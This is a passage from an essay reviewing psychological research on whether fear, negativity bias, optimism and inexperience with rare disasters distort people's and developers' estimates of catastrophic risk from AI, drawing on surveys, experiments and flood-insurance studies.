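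Isabelle Blanchette in 2006, and Elaine Fox and colleagues in 2007, asked people to search arrays of pictures and found that they spotted guns about as fast as snakes. Evolution cannot have prepared anyone for guns, so people must be able to learn to notice a modern threat just as quickly. They could perhaps learn to do the same with AI, although an AI with harmful goals, unlike a gun, has no shape they can recognise. A fast reaction to a modern object also doesn't show that the fear is exaggerated, because people have good reason to be wary of guns.

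A more promising argument starts from AI's resemblance to people. Lim, Yong and Tan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Motives, and Evolutionary Mismatch*, suggest that as AI mimics human speech and emotion, people may take it for a member of another group and want to protect themselves from it. Their argument is close to Clint's about strangers, but they support it with experiments. In one, people playing group games treated opposing robots worse than opposing humans, for example by subjecting them to blasts of noise.

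Lim and colleagues also describe how people are less competitive towards robots on their own team than towards humans on the opposing team. People's reactions to a machine therefore seem to depend on whose side it is on, and most people meet AI as an assistant that works for them. These experiments measured how people treat robots, not how likely they think an AI catastrophe is.

If seeming human sets off the alarm, describing AI in human terms should make it more frightening. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this with 718 Americans, who read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while others read "the mechanisms behind them" instead. Across both technologies, the wording made little or no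 difference to how far people agreed that humans might lose control of AI. One reading session may be too short to show an effect, and people who already talk to chatbots may think of them as humanlike however an article describes them.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a survey that is harder to reconcile with the theory about strangers. Researchers showed Americans arguments for AI risk and recorded how the respondents' probability of doom changed. The arguments that raised it most were about normal human processes getting out of hand, such as people building catastrophic tools. Arguments about dangerous new agents ranked lower. An evolved fear of strangers should have produced the opposite order, though the ranking is tentative because the survey was casual.

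### Dread and distance

Research by the psychologist Paul Slovic gives a reason to expect people to fear AI that doesn't depend on fears of snakes or strangers. In the 1970s and 1980s, he and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, and found that two qualities explained much of the difference between them. One was dread, which people felt most about hazards that seemed uncontrollable, deadly and catastrophic. The other was how new, invisible or poorly understood a hazard seemed. People rated dreaded hazards as especially risky. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. An AI catastrophe would be both dreaded and unfamiliar.

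Elke Weber, another psychologist, argued in 2006 that climate change did not scare people much because it was abstract and far off. She thought statistical descriptions of remote dangers rarely produce the gut reaction that moves people to act. An AI catastrophe is also abstract and far off.

Slovic and Weber disagree less than they seem to. Slovic's participants rated riskiness, Weber was explaining why people don't worry or act, and neither measured probability. The laypeople who rated nuclear power riskiest also thought it killed fewer people in a typical year than anything else they rated, so they seem to have been thinking of a rare disaster. Someone could likewise find AI terrifying and still put the chance of extinction at 1%.

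People can also believe the risk is high without feeling much alarm, and this appears to be common. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters. Of these, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Weber's theory could explain why these people feel so little urgency. It is harder to argue that dread produced their belief, although some may have said "likely" without much thought.

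Making the threat seem closer may not frighten people either. In March 2024, Anil Menon and a colleague told different groups of Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people told it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant date. The study was about jobs, so people might still react differently to the risk of extinction.

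### From attention to belief

Negativity bias could affect estimates of AI risk even if AI triggers no special fear. But the evidence for the bias comes from several kinds of experiment, most of which don't measure belief.

In a study published in 2019, Stuart Soroka, Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir measured the heart rates and sweating of more than 1,000 people in 17 countries as they watched news stories. On average, negative stories produced stronger reactions than positive ones, though individuals varied a great deal. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists portray human nature, says this pattern helps explain why negative news holds viewers' attention. But a strong physical reaction doesn't necessarily mean that viewers believe a threat is real, since people also sweat during horror films they know are fiction.

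Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analyzed tests in which the website Upworthy showed its visitors different headlines for the same stories. The data covered about 105,000 headline variations and 370 million viewings. For a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. That is a small effect, because people clicked only about 1.5% of the time, so an extra negative word gained three or four clicks per 10,000 viewings. Words linked to sadness attracted clicks, but words linked to fear slightly reduced them, which counts against the idea that an appetite for fear explains the audience for AI doom.

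Bad news also seems to spread further. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports this pattern for online news. *‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’* describes experiments in which people retold stories. They recalled more from stories with negative events, and ambiguous events turned negative as the story passed from person to person.

Uneven coverage could mislead even an unbiased reader. Suppose researchers publish 50 worrying findings about AI and 50 equally strong reassuring ones. If 60% of the worrying findings reach a reader but only 30% of the reassuring ones do, the reader sees 30 worrying findings and 15 reassuring ones. Unless they allow for this, they will think the evidence favours danger by two to one. But coverage could also be slanted towards good news. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) notes that earlier studies found media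 coverage of emerging technologies, including AI, tends to be positive.

Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014) provide the best evidence that bad news affects belief itself, in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*. Applying error management theory to what people hear from others, they argue that in our evolutionary past, rejecting a true claim did consistently more harm than believing a false one when the claim was about a hazard, but not when it was about a benefit. They therefore predicted that people would believe claims about hazards more readily.

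To test this, they wrote ten facts in two versions, one about a hazard and one about a benefit. For example, one version might say that 10% of the hikers on a trail get hurt, and the other that 90% enjoy it unharmed. Participants rated how likely each statement was to be true, from 1 to 7. Among 202 people, statements about hazards scored 4.74 on average and statements about benefits 4.34. Among another 977, the scores were 4.59 and 4.16. People who thought the world was dangerous showed a slightly larger gap.

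This finding usefully supports lowering estimates of AI risk, because it concerns belief and applies even if AI does not resemble a snake or a stranger. But some of the gap may be reasonable. Fessler and colleagues point out that a speaker who mentions the injured hikers is giving a warning, and a listener can sensibly take that into account.

The gap is also modest. As a crude guide, if the seven-point scale ran evenly from 0% to 100%, the scores in the first study would be about 62% and 56%, so people gave hazards odds about 1.3 times as high. If the median AI researcher's 5% were exaggerated by that much, correcting it would leave about 3.8%.

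Fessler and colleagues also looked for the bias in culture. Seven students judged whether each of 220 urban legends described a hazard, a benefit or both, and found hazards about three times as often as benefits. In 219 supernatural beliefs from 60 cultures, hazards were only about one and a half times as common as benefits. Claims about AI catastrophe could spread in the same way, but people can check some of them against experiments and working systems, which they can't do with supernatural beliefs.

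### What frightening material about AI does

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI threatening humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale. Ratings on that scale rose by 0.31 points, but the rise was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

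For the capability question, respondents rated how likely AI was to cause a disaster "or be capable of causing" it. Someone could therefore give a high rating because they thought AI could end humanity, while doubting that it would. Hoes and Gilardi recognised the problem and later asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years. In their main text, they report how the existential headlines affected these answers for immediate harms, but they do not report the effect for existential harms.

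Their participants also thought that existential outcomes, if they happened, would have roughly as much impact as immediate harms. People who had seriously considered human extinction would probably not say this. Some participants may have used all the scales to express general concern, so a small rise on one scale is poor evidence about the probability they would give.

Hou and colleagues also had another 97 people read more alarming material, taken from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Afterwards they thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety testing, but the results on loss of control were inconclusive. The questions about safety testing and control were different before and after the reading, so any change in those answers is hard to interpret. The answers about society changed the most clearly, and that question was the same both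 times.

Two other projects did collect probability estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports surveys taken before and after a March 2026 talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Soares summarised his case in about 13 minutes, then discussed objections and took questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median rose to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

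Fear could explain these changes, but newcomers who hear a serious argument for the first time may have good reason to change their minds, and the experts had probably heard it already. The study also had no comparison group that heard a calmer talk, and some people may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, who was one of the study's two authors.

AI Impacts found a weaker and less stable effect. When its researchers presented arguments for AI risk alone, people's estimates rose by an average of 1.3%, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. Estimates also depended on whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons. When the researchers added counterarguments, people lowered their estimates more often than they raised them. One of the researchers called it ["embarrassing (as a human)"] that counterarguments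 had reversed the effect so dramatically. If people automatically trusted warnings over reassurance, a few counterarguments should not have reversed it.

### The harms people fear most

Most people worry more about other harms from AI than about extinction. Participants in all of Hoes and Gilardi's groups thought immediate harms were more likely than extinction. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, a survey about technology in general, 84% of Americans were concerned about misinformation and 41% about the end of the human race. Experts' concerns are more varied. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of AI risk that concerned them most up to 2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer.

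Campaigners have noticed the same pattern. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people, though some of the researchers work for organisations that want the public to engage with AI policy.

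Evolved motives may still play a part in these near-term worries. Lim and colleagues expect people to react strongly when AI threatens their jobs, because jobs bring status and resources, which also mattered to our ancestors. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of American adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier.

Fear about jobs could then make people think extinction is more likely through the affect heuristic, the habit of judging something's risks by one's overall feeling about it. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* found that people with more negative attitudes to ChatGPT were more likely to see it as a potential danger to humanity. But people may also dislike ChatGPT because they think it is dangerous.

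A correlation between fear and high estimates of AI risk doesn't show that fear inflated the estimates, because the estimates may have caused the fear. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside an AI lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for great uncertainty, while almost nobody would accept a 10% risk when flying. A person who hears and believes the 10% figure will probably be frightened by it.

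### Do friendly chatbots switch the alarm off?

Alarming articles may frighten people about AI, but the few experiments on whether a pleasant and useful chatbot reassures them have found little change in their attitudes. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes*, 52 people's self-reported attitudes to AI chatbots averaged 3.37 after a period of friendly conversations with one and 3.40 after a period of writing a journal. *Attitudes towards AI counseling* found that people's attitudes to AI did not change after a counselling chat, whether or not they knew they were talking to a machine.

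Neither study asked about catastrophe, and people may see no connection between a chatbot that helps them write emails and a future system that could overpower humanity. YouGov tracked opinion over a longer period and found later in 2025 that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race had risen since March. Everyday use has evidently not reassured everyone, but AI also became more capable in that time, which is a reason for concern unrelated to evolved alarm.

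### The outages of November 2026

A cluster of technical failures shows how easily people can become alarmed about AI. Within about a week, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency all had problems. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that the Trump administration saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that cybercriminals had caused them. AI did have an indirect connection to such problems, because AI tools are finding security flaws and the rush to patch them can cause glitches.

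Conspiracy theories spread on social media anyway. The headline of Mathis (2026), *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, linked the failures to AI, and a summary of the article mentioned a panic-buying spree. Some worry about security was reasonable, and by the end of the month Grantham-Philips and colleagues had updated their story to include a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system.

The outages are weak evidence about extinction, because computers would sometimes fail in clusters whether or not AI was going to destroy humanity. Someone who raised their estimate from 5% to 10% because of the outages would be treating them as about twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. To find out whether people did this, researchers would need estimates from the same people before and after that week.

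### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could test how fear affects estimates of AI risk by giving two groups the same facts and arguments about AI, one in flat prose and the other with vivid descriptions and alarming pictures. Both groups would then estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, with the option to answer below 1%, and estimate it again a month later. Some participants should be experienced forecasters, because a passing fright among the general public would be weak evidence about expert estimates.

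If the frightening version raised estimates and the difference lasted, the pull of bad news would have affected beliefs about catastrophe. If it raised only worry, Slovic's distinction between riskiness and probability would apply to AI too. The study would have to be large. If answers had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, researchers would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, and about 6,300 for the same chance of detecting a one-point difference.

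Even a clear difference between the groups would not show which was closer to the truth, because flat prose might leave people too calm, as Weber would expect. Both groups should therefore also forecast AI events whose outcomes will be known within a year, such as whether a cyberattack does a given amount of damage. If the frightened group's forecasts turned out too high and the calm group's about right, researchers could calculate a correction for fear, at least for harms of that kind.

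## Does optimism about oneself extend to a risk everyone shares?

Fear may raise estimates of AI risk, while optimism should lower them. But psychologists use "optimism" for two different errors: wrongly thinking that you are safer than other people, and thinking that an event is less likely than it is. Suppose the average driver has a 10% chance of a serious crash. A driver with that same risk who puts the average at 40% and their own chance at 20% makes the first error but not the second, because they still overestimate the danger.

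Only an error about the event itself, not about your own chance of surviving it, can lower an estimate of human extinction. If everyone dies next year, you die too, so you can't consistently put the chance of that at 10% and your own chance of dying in it at 2%. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a smaller catastrophe, an AI disaster that kills more than a tenth of the people alive. Someone could expect such a disaster but also expect to survive it, which might make them calmer without changing the probability they gave.

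### Weinstein's students and their classmates

The classic evidence is about feeling safer than others. For *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. The events included owning a home, living past 80 and getting lung cancer. Overall, the students rated their chances as above average for good events and below average for bad ones.

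Some students really did have better prospects than their classmates, so Weinstein couldn't tell which individuals were wrong, only whether the group was biased. The students' actual chances must average out to the class average, so unbiased ratings above and below it should cancel out. Most researchers who copied his method used a scale from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely), on which an unbiased group should average zero.

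Harris and Hahn (2011), in a paper also called *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, showed that unbiased people can fail this test. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate the problem with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in Britain get. Imagine people who know their own future perfectly. The 6% who will get the disease circle +3, and the other 94% circle −1, for slightly less likely than average. The group's average is

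0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76,

which a researcher would read as optimism. To balance the others, the unlucky 6% would have to circle a number above 15, and the scale stops at 3. Small samples add to the problem because they often contain too few of the unlucky people.

A different artefact can make people look optimistic while they overestimate the danger. In a hypothetical case, 60 people out of 1,000 will get a disease, but everyone believes the figure is 120. A warning sign appears in 80% of those who will get it and 20% of those who won't, so 236 people have the sign and 764 don't. If everyone starts from 12% and applies Bayes' rule, people with the sign estimate their own risk at 35.3% and people without it at 3.3%. The average personal estimate is then 10.8%, which looks optimistic because it is below the 12% they give the average person, but it is above the true 6%.

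Something like this may have happened in Harris and colleagues' study of 102 women at Cardiff University. The women thought they were less likely than average to get lung cancer. They also guessed that about 12.6 in every 100 women in their year would get it, roughly twice the British rate.

The same women's answers also tested whether the artefacts could explain the apparent optimism. Truly optimistic people should expect more than their share of good events, however rare, whereas the artefacts would make people seem pessimistic about rare good events, because most people will miss out on them. Harris and colleagues therefore included more of these events. On a scale from −5 to +5, where negative scores meant less likely than average, the women averaged −0.32 for bad events, which is the usual result, but −0.46 for good ones. They thought they were likelier than average to own a home and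 less likely to marry a millionaire. An event's perceived frequency accounted for 58% of the variation between events, while its desirability accounted for none on its own.

*Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)* gives a psychological explanation for the same pattern. People think about their own low chance of a rare event and forget that the average person's chance is low too. On either explanation, wishful thinking isn't the cause, and Weinstein's result gives no reason to raise estimates of AI risk.

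### Learning from good news and bad news

Researchers can measure the second error more directly by tracking how someone's estimate changes. In Sharot, Korn and Dolan's *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (2011), 19 people in a brain scanner estimated their own chance of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery and Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, they saw the average chance for people in similar circumstances. In a second session, they estimated all 80 again.

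In the researchers' example, someone who puts their own risk of cancer at 40% lowers it to 31% after learning that the average is 30%, while someone who starts at 10% raises it only to 14%. Of the 19 participants, 15 changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. The size of their original error predicted the size of the change about twice as strongly after good news (a coefficient of 0.72) as after bad news (0.33). Participants remembered both kinds of figure equally well, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference.

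Shah and colleagues objected in 2016 that unbiased people could produce this pattern. Suppose you put your own chance of a robbery at 10%, because you live on a safe street, and the average person's at 40%. You then learn that the average is 30%. This is good news, because the average is lower than you thought. But the experimenters count it as bad news, because 30% is more than 10%, and if you don't raise your estimate, they conclude that you ignored it. Shah and colleagues also found that people responded more to bad news when the events were pleasant, which looks like pessimism.

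Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that the bias had survived in two earlier studies that also asked people to estimate the average. They attributed the apparent pessimism to Shah and colleagues' choice of mostly uncommon events. Simulated participants who had no bias and made random first guesses showed the same reversal between good and bad events.

Garrett and Sharot then ran their own test, with 142 young Americans and 54 everyday events that might happen in the next month. The events' average rates were centred on 50%. For unpleasant events, people changed their estimates by 10.7 percentage points after good news and 6.6 after bad. For pleasant events, the figures were 8.7 and 7.8. The researchers had excluded 56 of the original 200 participants for possible depression, so the results apply to people who aren't depressed.

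A bias of that size could greatly distort an estimate of AI risk. Suppose someone starts at 10% and reads ten pieces of evidence, five of which should each double the odds of catastrophe and five of which should each halve them. If they weighed all ten properly, they would end at 10%. If they gave each piece of bad news only 62% of its proper weight (the ratio of 6.6 to 10.7), they would end at about 3%.

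The argument continued after 2017. *Optimism where there is none* describes three experiments in which 300 people in total seemed to show the bias even for neutral events, where there was nothing to be optimistic about. If they did show it, the task itself produces at least some of the asymmetry. *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* reports a failure to replicate that finding.

This task can't easily settle the dispute because nobody knows a participant's true chance of being robbed. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem by using questions with known answers. In five experiments, 1,714 people tried to identify patterns, some of which could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. People were worse at recognising the threatening patterns, especially when the patterns were ambiguous. They showed no such bias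 when they stood to gain money.

This is better evidence of wishful thinking than the earlier studies provide, and evidence about AI is ambiguous. But the participants faced a shock or loss themselves during the experiment. In the orchard studies, where the danger was to a fictional child, greater severity raised estimates instead of lowering them.

### Optimism with no action attached

Even if the bias is real, evolution may not explain it. Error management theory predicts optimism where a failed attempt does little harm and success brings a large benefit. Jefferson (2017), in *Born to be Biased?*, argues that most experiments on optimism can't test this, because they measure beliefs that don't imply a particular action. In the snake example the obvious action is to jump, so a theorist can compare the harm from jumping needlessly with the harm from failing to jump. A person who thinks a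 mugging is unlikely might carry a defensive spray or might do nothing. Until we know which, we can't tell how much harm mistaken optimism would do. People might even feel safe because they already plan to be careful.

Some findings on optimism and behaviour contradict the theory. Jefferson challenges Haselton and Nettle's reading of optimism about health as confidence in one's own efforts, citing a study of a flu outbreak at a college in which unrealistically optimistic students were less inclined to take precautions such as washing their hands. They apparently trusted that carelessness would not harm them. Optimism can also make failure expensive, as when a founder keeps putting money into a doomed business. Jefferson admits that the evidence on health is mixed, since a 1992 study of HIV-positive men linked optimism about AIDS to healthier behaviour.

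The factors known to affect optimism have little to do with what people stand to gain or lose. People are less optimistic when they expect to have to justify their predictions, which suggests to Jefferson that they could have been more realistic all along. They are more optimistic when they can picture a typical victim who is unlike them, such as an overweight smoker having a heart attack. Both findings suggest that optimism should affect published forecasts of AI risk less than private guesses about illness, because forecasters often have to defend their numbers and human extinction has no typical victim.

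Most people can also do very little about AI. Jefferson points out that if no action is possible, optimism makes no difference to the outcome, so the theory doesn't predict whether people will be optimistic. She allows that a revised theory might work for immediate problems with obvious actions, like those our ancestors faced, but it couldn't be used to predict how people judge a catastrophe decades away. Her argument doesn't count against the experiments, so anyone applying them to AI has to look at how people judge shared risks.

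### Climate change and the pandemic

Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias*, asked whether people also favour good news about risks to the population. People did, but their existing beliefs could explain this, whereas the bias about their own risks was robust. The result is notable because Garrett and Sharot are among the main defenders of the optimism bias.

Kube, Huhn and Menzel (2025), in *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, used the same kind of task for a danger that affects everyone. Germans estimated the likelihood of harmful consequences of climate change, saw the scientific projections, and estimated again. The first study, of 109 people, found no significant bias: 48% gave more weight to bad news and 43% to good. In the second, of 604 people, 47% gave more weight to good news and 33% to bad. The bias was statistically significant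 but small, at 0.16 of a standard deviation.

Even that small bias shrank as people went through the task. Halfway through, some watched a talk in which Sharot explained the optimism bias, while others watched a clip from the football film *Bend It Like Beckham*. The amount the bias shrank didn't differ significantly between groups. Kube and colleagues warn that their participants were mostly young, female and highly educated. Climate change also has agreed scientific projections, whereas experts disagree a lot about AI, which may leave more room for wishful thinking.

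A pandemic threatens everyone but doesn't affect everyone equally, so people can still feel safer than others. *Risk perception and optimism during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Kuper-Smith, Doppelhofer and colleagues, 2021) reports that people in Britain, the United States and Germany thought they were less likely than others to catch the virus or pass it on. They did not think they were less likely to get severe symptoms.

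Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, gave 123 people a task like Sharot's. The 58 who did it outside the pandemic gave more weight to good news than to bad news about their own futures, but the 65 who did it during the pandemic weighed the two more evenly. Living through a shared crisis may therefore weaken even personal optimism, but an AI catastrophe might not give people time to adjust.

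Optimism extends to some other people. *Cultural Differences in Vicarious Optimism* (2025) describes people favouring good news about the futures of those they care about. Someone who cares about humanity might favour good news about everyone's future, but the climate studies suggest this effect would be small.

### Hopeful at home, gloomy about the country

These results fit Haselton and Nettle's evidence that people expect their own lives to improve and their country to get worse. Similarly, Globig, Blain and Sharot (2022) note in *Perceptions of personal and public risk* that people tend to estimate lower risks for themselves than for others. Kube and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that people are less optimistic about global problems than about their own futures. If this also holds for AI, personal optimism is a poor reason to think that people underestimate the chance of extinction.

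But people who are gloomy about society can still overlook many of its failures. *The Failure Gap* reports that people underestimated how often things go wrong in more than 30 areas of life. For example, people think one weapon gets past airport security for every five that actually do. The paper's explanation is that failures get less publicity than successes. AI companies could create a similar gap by announcing new abilities and keeping quiet about near misses. Readers who never heard about the near misses would then underestimate the danger, even if they were neither hopeful nor afraid.

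Jobs seem an obvious place to look for the same split in attitudes to AI. The Americans who told Quinnipiac University that AI would reduce job opportunities were answering about the whole economy, and many of them could reasonably expect to keep their own jobs. Suppose AI will eliminate one job in five, and every worker knows which ones. All of them will predict job losses, and 80% will say that their own job is safe. A poll would then find that most workers expect AI to eliminate other people's jobs but not their own, even though nobody had made a mistake.

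To detect real optimism, the pollster would have to ask each worker for the probability of losing their job by some date, then compare the average with the share who did lose one. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about how people judge their own risk from extinction, because extinction would kill everyone, whereas most workers are right to think they will keep their jobs when one in five disappears.

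### Developers judging their own systems

For most people, then, an AI catastrophe should be more like climate change than like a robbery, because it would affect everyone and they have little control over it. Developers would also die in an extinction, but the risk that their own system escapes control comes from a project they run. Critch's example of a team that thinks its system is safer than its rivals' therefore belongs with personal risks, like robbery.

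Business founders are a rough comparison for AI developers. About 35% of small American businesses survive for five years, according to figures from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman quoted in The Skeptic's Dictionary. Entrepreneurs put the chance of success at 81% for their own business and 60% for any business. If success means lasting five years, they were too optimistic about businesses in general, as well as about their own. AI developers might likewise underestimate the danger from AI as a whole. But people who expected to fail were less likely to start businesses, so the founders' optimism may come partly from self-selection.

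Developers also have money at stake. In the experiment in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), participants judged which of two states was true, and in some rounds they earned more if the true state was one the experimenter had picked. This moved their reported beliefs towards that state by 1.7 percentage points on average. The effect was stronger among people who appeared to adopt whichever explanation best fitted the evidence than among those who followed Bayes' rule. A developer who sees a model misbehave often has to choose between explanations too, such as a harmless bug or a harmful goal, and has far more at stake.

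Suppose ten companies each build a system with a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. Each company judges its rivals correctly but puts its own risk at 1%. The true chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26.3%, and each company would estimate it at 24.7%. Each company's optimism about its own system therefore barely lowers its estimate of the overall risk.

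The same mistake could have a much larger effect on what the companies do. If each one is willing to release a system with an estimated risk below 2%, all ten will go ahead, although accurate estimates would have stopped them all.

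## Do people underrate disasters that have never happened?

People might dismiss the danger of AI even without wishful thinking, because no such disaster has ever happened. Wiener's argument about rare catastrophes assumes that people make this error, and the classic evidence that they do comes from floods.

### Prisoners of experience

For a dissertation published in 1962, the geographer Robert Kates interviewed people who lived and worked on a flood plain in LaFollette, Tennessee. He concluded that people on flood plains are "very much prisoners of their experience", a line quoted in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). They struggled to imagine a flood that had never occurred, and they didn't worry about losses greater than those from recent floods. Yudkowsky extends this pattern to human extinction.

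Even after a real flood, people let their precautions lapse. Travis, in *Appreciation for a 1962 dissertation and its author Robert W. Kates (1929-2018)*, describes business owners who stocked up on sandbags right after a flood. They later got rid of the sand but kept the bags, and by the time they were interviewed, they weren't sure where the bags were.

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, found a similar pattern in insurance. Americans buy more flood insurance in the year after a flood, and the number of policies then steadily falls back to its old level. Communities that weren't flooded but shared a television market with flooded ones increased their coverage at a third of the rate. The pattern best fits people who sensibly revise their estimate of the risk after each flood but forget older floods or never heard of them. Some of the pattern may also come from the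 rule that households receiving federal disaster aid have to keep flood insurance.

In *Divergence between individual perceptions and objective indicators of tail risks*, Botzen, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2015) asked more than 1,000 homeowners in flood-prone parts of New York City how likely a flood was and how much damage it would do. Compared with a model based on 549 simulated storm surges, most people overestimated the chance of a flood and underestimated the damage. Those who had suffered little damage before were more likely to underestimate it. The survey took place in 2013, a year after Hurricane Sandy, so floods were probably on people's minds more than usual.

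Kates's upper limit therefore seems to apply more to how bad people think a disaster could be than to how often they expect one. That could still lower an estimate of AI risk, since such estimates count only very large disasters. Someone might be sure that AI will cause serious accidents but unable to picture one much worse than those in the news. They would give a high probability for an accident that kills 50 people and a very low one for extinction. A well-calibrated forecaster would also give a lower number for extinction, so the gap between the two answers doesn't show that they have made an error.

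Kates found that residents denied the danger of floods, and that engineers avoided the problem too, by denying how uncertain their estimates were. One engineering calculation of the flood to expect once in 1,000 years was about one and a half times as large as another source's maximum probable flood. Kates complained that the phrase "engineering judgment" hid how uncertain such figures were.

Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment that is more relevant to disasters nobody has thought of. People saw a diagram of reasons a car might not start and estimated how often each caused the problem. Some saw a shortened diagram without the starting system, the ignition or mischief. Leaving these out should have raised the estimate for "all other problems" from about 8% to 47%, but the estimate only doubled. Professional mechanics did almost as badly. In a second study, people who saw a shortened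 diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

A forecaster who lists the ways AI could cause a catastrophe will miss some, and this experiment suggests they will allow too little for the ones they missed. That is a good reason to raise an estimate built from such a list. But a list of the ways people might prevent a catastrophe will also be incomplete, and the forecaster should lower the estimate for the same reason.

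### Being told the odds and finding them out

People can make opposite mistakes about a risk depending on whether they learn about it from experience or from a description. People on a flood plain learn about floods mostly from experience, while a parent who reads that a vaccine causes seizures in one child in 14,000 learns from a description.

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) tested this on 100 students in Haifa, Israel, who chose between gambles for small sums. In one, they could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Half the students read these odds. The other half had a button for each option and could press both as often as they liked to see sample results before choosing one to play for real. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had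 sampled it.

The average loss was almost the same either way, so neither choice was foolish. But the students who had sampled acted as if the big loss was rarer than it was, while the readers acted as if it was more common than it was. Only 25 students in each group faced any one choice. The other five choices also showed differences in the expected directions, and four of those differences were statistically significant.

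Part of the explanation is that people don't sample much. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times in total before choosing, and 78% saw the rare result less often than its true probability implied. All 12 students who had seen the big loss less often than expected took the gamble that carried it, compared with six of the other 13.

Small samples usually make rare events look rarer still. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each time, the chance of never seeing it in 20 tries is

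0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

If an event has a 1% chance of happening on each try and 1,000 people each try 20 times, about 818 of them never see it and may conclude that it doesn't happen. About 165 see it once and would estimate its chance at 5% from their own sample. The other 17 or so see it at least twice. The average of all 1,000 estimates would still be about 1%, but more than four-fifths of the estimates would be too low. Each person would have to try about 300 times to cut the chance of missing the event to 5%.

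*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Choices based on experience differed from choices based on description by 9.7 percentage points on one measure and 13.4 on another. The difference was about 20 points when one option had a certain outcome, as in the example above. When both options were risky, the difference nearly vanished on one measure and was much smaller on the other.

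When people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible result in 36% of trials. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) reports an earlier suggestion that such sampling error explains the whole effect. Wulff and colleagues conclude that it is the largest cause but not the only one. In trials where the samples happened to match the true odds closely, a difference remained in five of the six problems they could check.

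Another cause may be that people give extra weight to whatever they saw last. In the Haifa experiment, the second half of each student's sample predicted 75% of their choices, while the first half predicted 59%. A rare event is unlikely to have happened recently, so people can neglect it even if they could state its probability correctly.

This research has limited bearing on AI risk estimates because the psychologists inferred how much weight people gave to rare events from their choices and did not ask for probabilities. They also counted anything with a chance of 20% or less as rare. A person who accepts a one in ten chance of losing a few cents may treat a one in a hundred chance of extinction quite differently.

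### Users of AI and readers about AI

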